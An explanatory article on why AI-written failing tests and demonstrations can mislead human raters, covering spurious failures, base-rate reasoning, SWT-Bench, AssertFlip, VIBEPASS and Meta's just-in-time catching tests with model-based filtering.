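# Misleading executable evidence: AI-written tests and demonstrations, and how far human raters trust them

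## What a failing test can and cannot show

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Programmers often attach a test to a bug report so that a colleague can run it and see the program go wrong instead of taking the reporter's word for it. AI models now write bug reports too. An AI model that inspects a piece of work and reports its flaws is called a critic. The person who judges the work, or the critic's report on it, is called the rater. A team acts on the rater's verdict, or an AI developer uses it in training.

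Executable evidence is a runnable test, script or demonstration offered to support a claim about software. Typically, a critic reads a proposed change to a program, claims that it contains a flaw, and attaches executable evidence, such as a failing test or a script that crashes. The rater runs the evidence, sees it fail, and has to decide whether to believe the claim.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AnyPoC* that AI bug finders produce many candidate reports, and that each remains a hypothesis until a developer checks it, which is slow. Their remedy is the proof of concept (PoC), a script, command sequence or specially made input meant to trigger the reported bug. They assume that a valid PoC establishes the bug, though a bug can be real without anyone managing to build a PoC for it. But a test that fails visibly on every run is not necessarily a valid PoC, because the failure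 can have nothing to do with the reported bug.

### The parts of a test

A unit test exercises one small piece of a program, often a single function. The software a test is meant to check is called the system under test. pytest's *Anatomy of a test*, part of the manual for a popular Python testing tool, divides a test into four steps. Setup prepares whatever the test needs, the action triggers the behaviour of interest, the assertion compares the result with the expected one, and cleanup keeps the test from disturbing the next. If the assertion does not hold or an error stops the test earlier, pytest prints "FAILED".

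Take an invented date parser, ten lines long:

```python
DAYS = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]

def parse_date(text):
    """Read day/month/year. Return None if there is no such day."""
    day, month, year = [int(part) for part in text.split("/")]
    longest = DAYS[month - 1]
    if month == 2 and year % 4 == 0:
        longest = 29
    if day > longest:
        return None
    return (year, month, day)
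```

The function cuts the text at the slashes, looks up the length of the month, and allows February a 29th day whenever the year divides by four. That last rule is too simple. Years that divide by 100 are not leap years unless they also divide by 400, so 2000 had a 29 February and 1900 did not. A critic claims, correctly, that `parse_date` accepts 29 February in years that lack one, and attaches this test:

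```python
def test_1900():
    text = "29/02/1900"          # setup
    result = parse_date(text)    # action
    assert result is None        # assertion
```

The function returns `(1900, 2, 29)` where it should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and pytest prints "FAILED".

The expected value `None` is this test's oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. An oracle can be a fixed value, as here, a second program that computes the right answer, or a person looking at the screen.

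### Five links between a failure and a claim

*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) sets out testing research's standard account of how a test reveals a fault. The test runs the faulty code, the program's internal state becomes wrong, the wrong state spreads to the output, and an assertion detects it. In `test_1900`, the leap-year line runs, `longest` becomes 29, the function returns a date instead of `None`, and the assertion fails.

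That account starts from a fault and follows it forward to a failure. A rater has only the failure and needs to work back to a fault. The inference holds if the test runs the real system under test, in a realistic environment, reaches the behaviour that the critic complained of, fails because of that behaviour, and compares it with a requirement that actually applies. `test_1900` has all five links. Each of the next five tests lacks one, and each of them, run in a fresh session, also prints "FAILED":

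```python
def test_stand_in():
    parse_date = Mock(return_value=(1900, 2, 29))
    assert parse_date("29/02/1900") is None

def test_altered_table():
    DAYS[1] = 29
    assert parse_date("29/02/1901") is None

def test_hyphens():
    assert parse_date("29-02-1900") is None

def test_valid_field():
    assert parse_date("29/02/1900").valid is False

def test_year_2000():
    assert parse_date("29/02/2000") is None
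```

`test_stand_in` never runs the parser. A mock is a stand-in that lets a test run without a real component, and programmers often use mocks, for instance to avoid charging a real credit card. Here the mock replaces the function being tested, so the wrong answer comes from the test's own first line.

`test_altered_table` does run the parser, but only after changing the length of February to 29 days, which nobody using the function would do. Barr and colleagues count configuration, platform settings and database contents as test inputs, along with the text a tester types, and any of them can cause a strange result. Zhao and colleagues therefore require a valid proof of concept to exercise the system through realistic use.

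The same altered table can also produce a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. For example, a test that `parse_date` rejects 29 February 1901 passes on its own but fails if `test_altered_table` ran earlier in the same session and left its change behind. pytest's *Flaky tests* traces most flakiness to uncontrolled state of this kind. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that many kinds of flakiness cannot be detected from the test's code alone. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that only about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result, yet about 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) interprets that figure as five false alarms in every six failures, which is a slightly stronger claim than Micco's, since a flaky test can also fail because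 of a real bug.

Rerunning a test exposes some flakiness, but it does not reveal when a consistent failure has a cause outside the change being tested. Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, studied such failures in seven open-source projects that run automated checks on every change. In a random sample of 383 failures, developers had explicitly marked 45 as unrelated to the change under review. The true number may be higher, because developers do not label every case.

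In `test_hyphens`, the parser stops with an error while trying to read the numbers, before it reaches the leap-year rule. Perhaps the parser should accept hyphens, but that would be a separate bug from one in the leap-year rule.

`test_valid_field` is probably the hardest of the five to recognize as misleading. The real parser runs, reaches the faulty line and returns the wrong answer. But the test then looks up a field called `valid` on the result, which no result of `parse_date` has, so Python raises an error whatever the parser returned. The failure is therefore no evidence for the claim, even though the claim is true.

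The oracle in `test_year_2000` is wrong because it requires the parser to reject a day that existed. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, also use leap years as their running example, and propose asking what one could point to in defense of an oracle's verdict. For `test_1900`, one could point to the function's description and the calendar. The assertion in `test_year_2000` looks much the same, but its only support is a rule the critic half remembered. In 42 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle's verdict had no external specification behind it and came from sources such as the existing code or what the model had learned in training.

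Sometimes reasonable people disagree about the requirement. Russia kept the Julian calendar until 1918, so a historian there could call 29 February 1900 a valid date. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a program has one true oracle, or standard for correctness, because one engineer's may differ from another's. In practice, it suggests leaving the decision to the author of the change.

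A spurious failure is a test failure that the claimed flaw did not cause. All five tests above produce one. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, "An assertion failure is ambiguous." The fault may lie in the test, the program, the environment or someone's reading of the requirement.

### Crashes, and failures that depend on intent

Given 10/13/2024, the American form of 13 October 2024, `parse_date` looks for a thirteenth month, reads past the end of its table and stops with an error. A rater can recognise this as a problem without knowing what the function is for. Barr and colleagues call a check like this an implicit oracle. It needs no specification, only general knowledge, such as that memory errors and sudden stops are nearly always faults. When `parse_date` accepts 29 February 1900, however, the output looks normal, and only someone who knows the calendar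 and the parser's purpose can object to it. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that silent errors of meaning can go unnoticed when testing relies on crashes alone.

So when a program crashes, a critic needs little further evidence of what the program was required to do, which gives critics who hunt for crashes an advantage. The other four links still need checking. `test_hyphens` and `test_valid_field` both end in Python errors that a hurried reader could mistake for parser crashes. Liang and colleagues describe the same problem in fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. A crash there may only mean that the generated code called the program in a way its rules forbid. A crash can also be what the specification calls for. Barr and colleagues mention that a crash can be the desired outcome in systems for finding crashes, and many Python functions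 deliberately raise an error to reject bad input.

### Fail-to-pass

Suppose a programmer corrects the leap-year rule and runs all six tests again, each in a fresh session. `test_1900` now passes, but the other five still print "FAILED" because the flaw didn't cause their failures.

This is the idea behind fail-to-pass, the requirement that a test fail on the faulty version of a program and pass on the corrected one. It sorts the six tests properly without anybody having to read them. It also removes a sizeable class of AI-written tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measured how often generated tests demand behaviour found in neither the buggy nor the fixed version, and so fail on both. The share was around 16%, and around 18% when the prompt told the model to identify potential bugs and propose fixes. (The second prompt also found more real bugs,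 so the trade may be worth making.)

A test can pass the fail-to-pass check and still reject a repair that is just as good as the known one. The larger difficulty for a critic is that the check needs a corrected version of the code. Researchers who build benchmarks from a project's history have one. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) describes how they run the tests before and after the known repair and keep the cases where the outcome changes. A critic reviewing new code has only the current version, and nobody has yet agreed that it needs correcting.

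If the critic wrote its own repair, the repair and the test would share any misunderstanding the critic started with. For example, a critic that wrongly treated 2000 as a non-leap year would change a correct parser to reject 29 February 2000, and `test_year_2000` would go from fail to pass.

### How far a failure should move a rater

Without a corrected version, a rater can read the test for broken links and can also reason from rates. Suppose that 10% of the changes a critic flags are really faulty. Suppose also that the critic's tests fail on 60% of the faulty changes and on 10% of the sound ones. These are invented figures. For 1,000 flagged changes they give:

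| | Test fails | Test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty change | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound change | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 failures, 60 come from faulty changes. A failing test therefore raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 40% (60/150). In general, if *b* is the share of flagged changes that are faulty, *d* the failure rate on faulty changes and *r* the failure rate on sound ones, the probability of a fault after a failure is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*r*).

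Forty percent is four times the starting figure, so the test was worth running. But it is still less than even odds, which tends to surprise people who have just watched a program fail. Sound changes outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so even a modest rate of spurious failures produces more failures than the real faults do. The failure rate on sound changes therefore matters most. If the tests caught every faulty change but failed just as often on sound ones as before, the 40% would rise only to 53%. If they still missed four in ten faulty changes but failed on just 1% of sound ones, it would rise to 87%. If they failed equally often on sound and faulty changes, a failure would carry no information about whether a change was faulty.

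In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, names two errors: the miss, where a tester believes a faulty program has passed, and the false alarm, where a tester believes a sound one has failed. Liang and colleagues recommend measuring both by running a set of tests against programs known to be faulty and against varied programs known to be correct. A rater reading a critic's report seldom has these measurements. A critic's error rates can also vary, and its false alarm rate on sound changes rises if it keeps trying until something fails.

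Overtrust means giving evidence more weight than its reliability warrants. With the figures above, a rater who is 90% sure of a fault after seeing a failing test overtrusts it, even when the change turns out to be faulty. A rater who is 40% sure has made no mistake if the change turns out to be sound. A single error therefore doesn't show overtrust, which appears over many cases when the rater's confidence exceeds the share of claims that prove true. Acting on a report is not in itself overtrust either, because spending an hour investigating can be sensible when the chance of a fault is 40%.

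Raters can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real failure. Micco found that people at Google quite commonly ignored legitimate failures in flaky tests because so many earlier failures had been false alarms, and some of the code they let through was broken.

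## Tests that fail without reproducing the reported bug: the SWT-Bench study

The table above used invented failure rates. Researchers have measured real ones for a narrower task, in which the bug is real and only the test may be wrong. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses bug reports from twelve popular open-source Python projects, all for bugs that developers had since fixed. An AI model receives one report and the code from before the fix, and has to write tests that reproduce the bug. The evaluators run these tests on the code from before and after the fix. The model succeeds if at least one test fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code, and no test fails on the fixed code.

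The full set has 1,983 tasks. Most studies use either Lite, a subset of 276 tasks, or Verified, a subset of 433 tasks that developers checked by hand for clear reports and sound reference tests. Mündler and colleagues discarded another 311 tasks, mostly because the projects' own tests sometimes failed even on the repaired code. In some of these tasks, web requests occasionally returned a server error unrelated to the repair.

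As with the date parser, someone who has only the faulty code sees only the first run, where a good test and one that fails spuriously look the same. The tool that writes the test also has only the faulty code.

Mündler and colleagues tried several tools, all running on GPT-4 (a 2023 OpenAI model), on the Lite subset. The table below sorts the tasks by what three of the tools achieved. The third and fourth columns were calculated by subtraction from the published figures. LIBRO writes several tests and keeps the one whose error most resembles the bug report. SWE-agent+ is a coding agent, a model that can search files, edit them and run commands over many steps. It is instructed to run its tests before submitting them.

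| Method | A test reproduces the bug | Tests fail at first, but none reproduces the bug | No test fails at first | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 10.1% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 10.5% |
| LIBRO | 15.2% | 44.9% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| SWE-agent+ | 19.2% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 14.5% |

SWE-agent+ produced a failing test on 46.4% of the tasks and reproduced the reported bug on 19.2%, so about two in five of its failing tests reproduced the bug. For LIBRO, it was one in four. LIBRO's result is discouraging because it had already compared the error with the bug report, which is roughly what a careful rater would do.

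Every bug in SWT-Bench is real, so a rater who believed all the reports would never be wrong about whether a bug existed. A test that fails for an unrelated reason does harm here by sending the programmer to the wrong part of the code and by still failing after a correct repair. A critic whose claims are sometimes false could produce the same kinds of failure as evidence for bugs that don't exist, but SWT-Bench does not measure how often that happens.

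### What went wrong in 435 tests

Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, studied why AI-written tests fail to reproduce reported bugs. They ran two open-source tools on the Verified subset of SWT-Bench: OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, and AssertFlip, a tool built for reproducing bugs. They paired each tool with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. The four combinations produced 994 tests, of which 435 did not reproduce the bug.

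Two of the researchers independently labelled each unsuccessful test using its error output, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Because they developed the labels as they went, the kappa is stronger evidence that they applied the labels consistently than that the labels identify the true causes.

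| Class | Subclass | Tests | Share of the 435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure | Environment error | 120 | 28% |
| | Wrong call to a library | 101 | 23% |
| | Output expected in a different format | 26 | 6% |
| | No test written | 7 | 2% |
| | Wrong file path | 4 | 1% |
| | Whole class | 258 | 59% |
| Misimplementation | Steps unrelated to what triggers the bug | 65 | 15% |
| | Wrong assertion | 58 | 13% |
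| | Wrong input or mock | 35 | 8% |
| | Whole class | 158 | 36% |
| Requirement misunderstanding | Edge case | 13 | 3% |
| | Behaviour described in the report | 6 | 1% |
| | Whole class | 19 | 4% |

(The percentages in the paper's own text are mostly shares of all 994 tests, so they come out lower.)

The study does not separate tests that failed for the wrong reason from tests that never failed, but the definitions allow a rough split of these counts. In seven cases there was no test to run. The other four mechanical subclasses, with 251 tests, normally end in an error or a rejected comparison on both versions of the code, which makes them spurious failures. The remaining 177 may have failed or passed, since a test with the wrong input can either stop with an error or miss the bug and pass. So between 58% and 98% of the 435 probably failed spuriously. The rest were useless as evidence but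 unlikely to fool anyone, because a passing test plainly doesn't support a critic's claim that there is a bug.

The study's clearest example is astropy-7166, a task from the astronomy library Astropy. The test command included the option `--no-header`, which the installed version of pytest did not recognise. Pytest therefore stopped with an error before running any of the test, and no repair to Astropy could have changed that. A rater who reads the error message will probably notice that the failure is unrelated to the reported bug, because the message is about the command line and contains nothing from the bug report. A script that checks only whether the run ended in an error cannot distinguish this failure from one caused by the bug.

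The cause is harder to see in pytest-5262, a bug in pytest itself, which is one of the twelve projects. The report said that `EncodedFile`, a wrapper that pytest puts around an output stream, should not accept binary data. AssertFlip's test replaced the underlying stream with a mock that did not behave like Python's standard input and output interfaces. The outcome therefore depended on the mock, which the fix to `EncodedFile` did not change. The test concerns the right part of pytest, so a rater has to know how a real stream behaves to reject it.

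The third example, django-15629, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's migrations library updates a database's tables when a program's data definitions change, and the task required the test to use it. OpenHands, running on GPT-5-mini, wrote a correctly formatted test that did not use the library, so the test ran in conditions where the bug report did not apply. The test's code has no obvious error, so a rater would have to compare it with the report to notice that the library is missing.

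With GPT-4o-mini, OpenHands never got that far on the same task, because its test stopped at a missing module. Filippelli and colleagues suggest a general pattern in which a better model avoids crude errors, and some of its tests then run long enough to fail for subtler reasons. The counts fit this pattern, though they are small. When OpenHands switched from the older model to the newer one, the share of unsuccessful tests fell from 92% (180 of 196) to 39% (182 of 464). Among the unsuccessful tests, mechanical failures fell from 71% to 55%, and misunderstood requirements rose from 2% to 6%.

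Environment errors would also be less common with better models than they are in the table. Of the 120, 81 came from OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini. Without that combination, environment errors make up 15% of the unsuccessful tests. A rater working with a stronger critic should expect fewer spurious failures, but should also expect a smaller proportion of them to be recognizable from the error message.

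### Writing a passing test first

AssertFlip tries to remove spurious failures before anyone sees them. Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *AssertFlip*, start from the observation that a generated test can fail for a great many reasons unrelated to the bug, such as a bad import, a missing setup step or a function that doesn't exist. Checking for all of them is difficult, whereas checking that a test passes is easy. They therefore ask the model for a test that passes on the faulty code by expecting the wrong behaviour, and only then turn it around. For the date parser, the two stages would look like this:

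```python
def test_first_stage():
    assert parse_date("29/02/1900") == (1900, 2, 29)   # passes

def test_second_stage():
    assert parse_date("29/02/1900") is None            # fails
```

The model writes a plan and then the first-stage test, which the tool runs. If the test stops with an error, the model receives the error message and revises the test, repeatedly if necessary. Once the test passes, the model changes its assertion to check for the correct behaviour and changes as little else as possible. The tool runs the inverted test, then uses a separate prompt to ask a model whether the resulting failure comes from the reported bug. If the answer is no, or if the first-stage test never passes, the process starts again with a new plan, up to ten times. If no attempt succeeds, the tool submits no test.

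To isolate the effect of the inversion, Khatib and colleagues also ran the whole process asking for a failing test from the start. Using GPT-4o on the Verified subset, this version produced 330 tests, of which 105 (32%) reproduced the bug. The pass-first version produced 326, of which 189 (58%) did.

A first-stage pass proves that the test can run from start to finish. Among the misleading date-parser tests, requiring one would stop `test_valid_field`, which ends in an error whatever value it expects. It would usually stop `test_hyphens` too, although AssertFlip permits tests that pass by expecting an error. The other three would get through. The mock in `test_stand_in` always returns the wrong date, so a first-stage test that expects that date passes, and the inverted test fails. The altered table has the same effect. In `test_year_2000`, the parser correctly accepts 29 February 2000, and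 the first-stage test passes. A model that incorrectly treats 2000 as a non-leap year then inverts the correct expectation into an incorrect one.

Filippelli and colleagues found a wrong expectation in one of AssertFlip's own tests, for astropy-14309. The report described an `IndexError`, the error Python raises when a program reads past the end of a list. The model wrote the test to require an empty list once the error was gone, but the correct result included valid file formats. On the faulty code, such a test would most likely fail with the same error as in the report, so a rater comparing the two would see a match, even though the test would also reject the repaired code.

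The final check by a model catches some of these. Without it, AssertFlip produced 352 tests, of which 167 were good. With it, AssertFlip submitted 326, of which 189 were good. The other 137 did not reproduce the bug, even though each had passed on the faulty code, failed after inversion and passed the model's check. Khatib and colleagues acknowledge that this check sometimes accepts bad tests and rejects good ones. Allowing ten new plans instead of none raised the number of good tests from 141 to 189, but it also raised the number of bad ones from 78 to 137.

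The newer model, GPT-5-mini, helped here too. Filippelli and colleagues found that 45 of AssertFlip's 263 tests were unsuccessful (17%), compared with 39% for OpenHands. Only five of the 45 were environment errors. OpenHands still reproduced more bugs because it submitted far more tests, so a team choosing between the two would have to weigh the extra reproduced bugs against the extra false alarms.

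### Can a hint fix the test?

Filippelli and colleagues also tried to repair some of the failures. They took eleven tasks, added a sentence to each bug report addressing the earlier test's mistake, and ran AssertFlip again with GPT-5-mini. In pytest-5262, for example, they added an instruction to imitate the behaviour of the standard Python interfaces that the mock had got wrong. Seven of the eleven new tests reproduced the bug. These included all three that replaced tests with wrong assertions and both that replaced tests with faulty mocks, but only two of the six that replaced tests with wrong library calls.

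I am cautious about this result because the researchers already knew what was wrong with each test, and that alone limits its practical use.

The hint for astropy-14309 asked for assertions covering every file format that the function should return, which comes close to supplying the answer. Someone with only the faulty code would not know to write that hint. The study reports no second run with the original bug reports. Because the models' results vary between runs, a few of the seven might have succeeded on a second run without any hint.

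The wider study covers two small models, two tools and one benchmark of Python projects, and better systems now score much higher. LogicStar, a company that helped develop the benchmark, reported 84% on the Verified subset in *SWT-Bench Verified* (September 2025), up from a previous best of 75.8%. Its system combines several models and agents. On the Lite subset, the SWT-Bench leaderboard in March 2026 listed DevstralTestGen at 89.1%, in a separate group for tools that write stand-alone scripts. The best tool that fits its tests into a project's existing test suite scored 52.5%.

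Results on a similar benchmark in AL, a language for business software, suggest how much success varies between attempts. Microsoft's *Test Generation* lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 60.4% on average, but at 37.6% when a task counts only if all five attempts succeed. None of these scores distinguishes a tool that submits nothing when it is unsure from one that submits a misleading failing test, because both count as failures.

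Developers may not want a test even if it meets the benchmark's standard. Kitsios, Castelluccio and Bacchelli (2025), in *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing*, ran a bot in three open-source projects for three months. Unlike the tools above, the bot had access to the proposed repair, so it offered developers only tests that failed before the repair and passed after it. The developers considered six of the eleven tests valid. The sample is small, but it suggests that fail-to-pass scores overstate how many tests a project would want to keep.

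### When a model relies on the bad test

Programs that repair code can also use tests. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, gave models 173 faulty solutions to programming puzzles, told them that each had a bug, and asked them to fix it. The models did this under three conditions: without a test, with a test that the same model had written in a separate run, and after writing a test as part of the repair.

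On average, the models repaired 47.6% of the solutions without a test, 45.9% with the separately written test and 41.6% when they wrote their own first. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate fell from 70.5% to 56.0% when it wrote its own test, while GPT-5 mini's rose slightly, from 35.0% to 37.5%.

Bansal and colleagues also looked only at cases where both tests exposed the bug. In these cases, models that wrote their own test did about as well (64.2%) as models without one (63.9%). Most of the overall loss must therefore have come from cases where at least one test missed the bug. *VIBEPASS*, a blog post from Salesforce, the company behind the research, concludes that models fixate on the bad test and change the code in the wrong direction.

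That reading is plausible, but it does not explain why separately written tests lowered the success rate to 57.8% even when they exposed the bug. The blog post also suggests that writing a test takes up effort that weaker models would otherwise put into the repair.

Tests seem more useful for choosing among finished repairs. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both repairs and tests, and kept a repair only if none of the tests failed on the repaired code. This more than doubled the proportion of correct repairs among those kept, to 47.8%, but also discarded four in five of the correct ones.

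## Failing tests sent to engineers at Meta

The SWT-Bench tools worked only on real bugs, but a critic that reviews newly written code mostly sees sound changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has worked under these conditions since September 2025. When an engineer at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, proposes a change to its server software, language models try to write a test that fails on the changed code and passes on the version before it, called the parent. This takes many attempts, so the system runs overnight and only handles changes that a separate program has flagged as high-risk.

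*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* defines a weak catch as any test that fails on a proposed change, and a strong catch as a weak catch that should fail because the change contains a bug. When Becker and colleagues count weak catches, they include only tests that also pass on the parent revision. The figures below use the same rule.

The parent version is always available, unlike the corrected version that fail-to-pass requires. The system discards a test with a bad import because it fails on both versions. For the same reason, it also discards tests that reveal old bugs, such as `test_1900`, which would fail on the date parser before and after an unrelated change. The system can therefore find only regressions, meaning behaviour that worked before the change and broke because of it.

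The parent is also not a standard of correctness. Suppose a programmer repairs the parser's leap-year rule, and a model writes this test:

```python
def test_old_behaviour():
    assert parse_date("29/02/1900") == (1900, 2, 29)
```

The test passes on the parent and fails on the repaired parser, so it is a weak catch, but the only change it detected is the repair. Programmers usually change code to change its behavior, so a system that looks for differences in behavior will find many intended ones.

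### Two ways to look for a regression

Both of Meta's methods build on mutation testing, in which a tool plants a deliberate fault in a copy of a program and checks whether any test fails. The faulty copy is called a mutant. Meta (2025) had already described a mutation testing tool named ACH. An engineer describes a kind of bug, and ACH plants many bugs of that kind, then writes tests that catch them.

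Becker and colleagues call the simpler method "dodgy diff", "diff" being Meta's word for a proposed change. It treats the engineer's change as if it were a mutant. The model looks for a test that distinguishes the changed code from the parent, regardless of what the engineer intended. Whether the difference is a mistake is left for later.

The other method starts with a model inferring the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary. The model then lists ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong. For each risk, the system builds a mutant of the parent and writes a test that passes on the parent and fails on the mutant. It then runs the test on the engineer's actual change.

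Suppose an engineer wants the date parser to accept hyphens as well as slashes. The model might predict that the engineer will forget to check the length of the month in the new code. It would add that fault to the old parser and write a test requiring `parse_date("31/04/2024")` to return `None`. If the engineer has dropped the check, the test fails. This test is more likely to express a real requirement than `test_old_behaviour`, because nobody adding hyphens would want the parser to accept 31 April. But it depends on the model having understood the purpose of the change.

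### From 22,126 tests to eight bugs

Becker and colleagues compared these two methods with test generators that are given no information about the change. Some of those generators must add coverage, which means their tests must run lines of code that no existing test runs.

| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence, while writing ordinary tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not given |
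| Any test that passes on the parent | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Tests that also add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% | not given |
| ACH, with planted faults | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Inferred intention and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| All methods | 22,126 | 231 | 1.0% | not given |

The 13,001 tests in the first row came from Meta's existing generator, which had been trying to write tests that pass, but these failed on the changed code. (The paper's table labels them as tests generated, but the text describes them as failing tests.) Only 29 passed on the parent. For the other 12,972, there is no evidence that the change had anything to do with the failure. A rater who saw one of these failures without the result from the parent would have had about a 1 in 450 chance of seeing one that depended on the change.

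The 6.4% in the intention row is a share of tests, 52 out of 811. The method wrote tests for 617 changes and produced at least one weak catch for 49 of them, or 7.9%.

Becker and colleagues summarise the comparison as a fourfold increase over ordinary test generation. Together, the two methods that take the change into account produce weak catches at about four times the rate of ACH and the coverage-based generator (3.8% against 0.9%), but at about twice the rate of the generator whose tests only have to pass on the parent.

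These percentages don't measure how many bugs the tests found, so the team contacted 41 engineers between mid-September and the end of October 2025 about weak catches in their changes. Eight cases (19.5% of the 41) turned out to be real bugs. The 41 weak catches in the dodgy-diff row are a separate set from November.

The team had chosen promising cases to ask about, so the 19.5% applies to reports that had passed human screening. The share among all weak catches must be much lower, since Becker and colleagues describe nearly all of them as false positives. The sample is also small, so the long-run rate for screened reports could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The figure does not measure how many bugs the system missed, because nobody knows how many the changes contained.

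Four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures in production, according to a detailed analysis that the team made of each. Two others led engineers to add protective code, and in the last two cases the authors abandoned their changes. Half is a high proportion, as Becker and colleagues would expect only 5% to 20% of bugs to be serious. They credit the selection of high-risk changes, but warn that they have too little data for a firm conclusion. (Elsewhere in the paper they mention seven bugs and a serious share of 43%, which don't match the other counts.)

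Preventing four serious failures may well justify asking 33 engineers a question that turns up no bug. But a rater who took each of the 41 reports as proof of a bug would have been wrong four times out of five. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) made a similar mistake, presenting the fourfold increase in failing tests as an increase in bugs detected, and the 41 cases as "issues" that the system had identified.

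Some evidence also suggests that a weak catch means very little before any filtering. In an appendix, Becker and colleagues compare changes that engineers accepted with changes that they abandoned, reverted or sent back for more work. Weak catches made up 13.4% of 1,139 samples from the accepted group and 11.4% of 941 from the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But acceptance is only a rough guide to soundness, because reviewers let some bugs through and engineers abandon changes for many reasons. Becker and colleagues also suspect that abandoned changes are often half-finished, which would give the tests fewer differences to detect.

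### Where the false alarms come from

In October and November 2025, engineers on the team read 600 weak catches, looking for recurring patterns that indicate a false alarm. One engineer assessed each case and at least one other checked the assessment. They listed 14 patterns and rated 12 as highly likely to indicate a false alarm. They describe the process as informal, and they did not measure how often they agreed or report how often each pattern appeared.

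The simplest cause of a false alarm is a broken test runner, the program that starts the tests and collects their results. If the runner works during the run on the parent revision but breaks during the run on the changed code, the result looks like a regression. The same happens if a web server goes down between the two runs.

Broken mocks are harder to recognise. A mock written for the old code may imitate a component only as the old code used it. If the new code calls the component differently, the mock may return nonsense where the real component would have worked. The team found that the models often wrote incorrect mocks. The team is confident that a failure is a false alarm when the log shows that the mock broke, and less confident when the mock only seems responsible.

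Reflection lets a program inspect its own parts while it runs, for example by looking up an internal function by name. A test can use it to reach code that the rest of the program never accesses directly. If an engineer then renames the internal function, the test fails, even though nothing has changed for the program's users.

A type mismatch occurs when a change alters the type of value a function returns. Suppose the date parser starts returning a Python `date` object instead of three numbers. A test that compares the result with `(2024, 10, 13)` now fails, even though the date is correct. The failure can still be useful if another part of the program expects the three numbers, but the engineer who changed the type probably already knows about that.

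Some tests require key-value pairs, which are labelled entries such as "year: 2024" and "month: 10", to appear in a fixed order. If the new code lists the month first, a strict comparison fails, although programs that look up entries by label would be unaffected. Other tests check for particular function calls. For example, a test might require exactly two database queries and fail when an engineer makes the program faster by storing the first answer.

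In the failures involving reflection, types, order and function calls, the test runs the real code and fails because of the change, but it only enforces how the old code happened to work. In SWT-Bench, by contrast, mechanical failures were the largest class. Running the tests on the parent should remove many of those, leaving a larger proportion of failures that a rater cannot dismiss by reading the error message.

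### Filtering by rules and by a panel of models

Meta turned these patterns into rules that a program can check against the change, the test and the log. The program gives each weak catch a score from −1, for a very likely false alarm, to 1, for a very likely bug. Other rules raise the score, most of them when behaviour changes in a way that the engineer's purpose does not explain. For example, any change in behaviour is suspicious if the engineer only meant to reorganise some code, and so is a list that becomes empty when no edited line directly affects it.

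The second filter is a panel of language models that includes Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model receives the test, its error output, the change and the inferred intention. It rates the likelihood of an unexpected bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median rating. Llama also answers yes or no, and the system converts the probability of that answer into a separate score. The models add short explanations for the human reviewers.

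Becker and colleagues cut human review by about 70% by discarding the weak catches that the models scored lowest. They also report a precision above 98%, meaning that more than 98% of the tests the models dismissed were false alarms. In a footnote, they caution against making much of this figure. Nearly all weak catches are false alarms, so a program that dismissed all of them without checking would also achieve high precision. They consider the 70% reduction the more important result.

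The saving is a benefit only if the discarded tests contained few real bugs. Becker and colleagues believe that they lost none, but the precision figure can't rule out missed bugs. If 70% of the 600 tests were discarded, an error rate of just under 2% among those 420 could mean as many as eight missed bugs, the same number that the engineers confirmed.

The appendix also suggests that a single model too readily treats a failing test as evidence of a real bug. Of 256 weak catches on changes that engineers had accepted or turned down, Llama's yes-or-no score classified 124 (48%) as real bugs, while the panel's median rating classified 36 (14%) that way. If nearly all 256 were also false alarms, Llama greatly overestimated the number of real bugs, and the panel was much more accurate.

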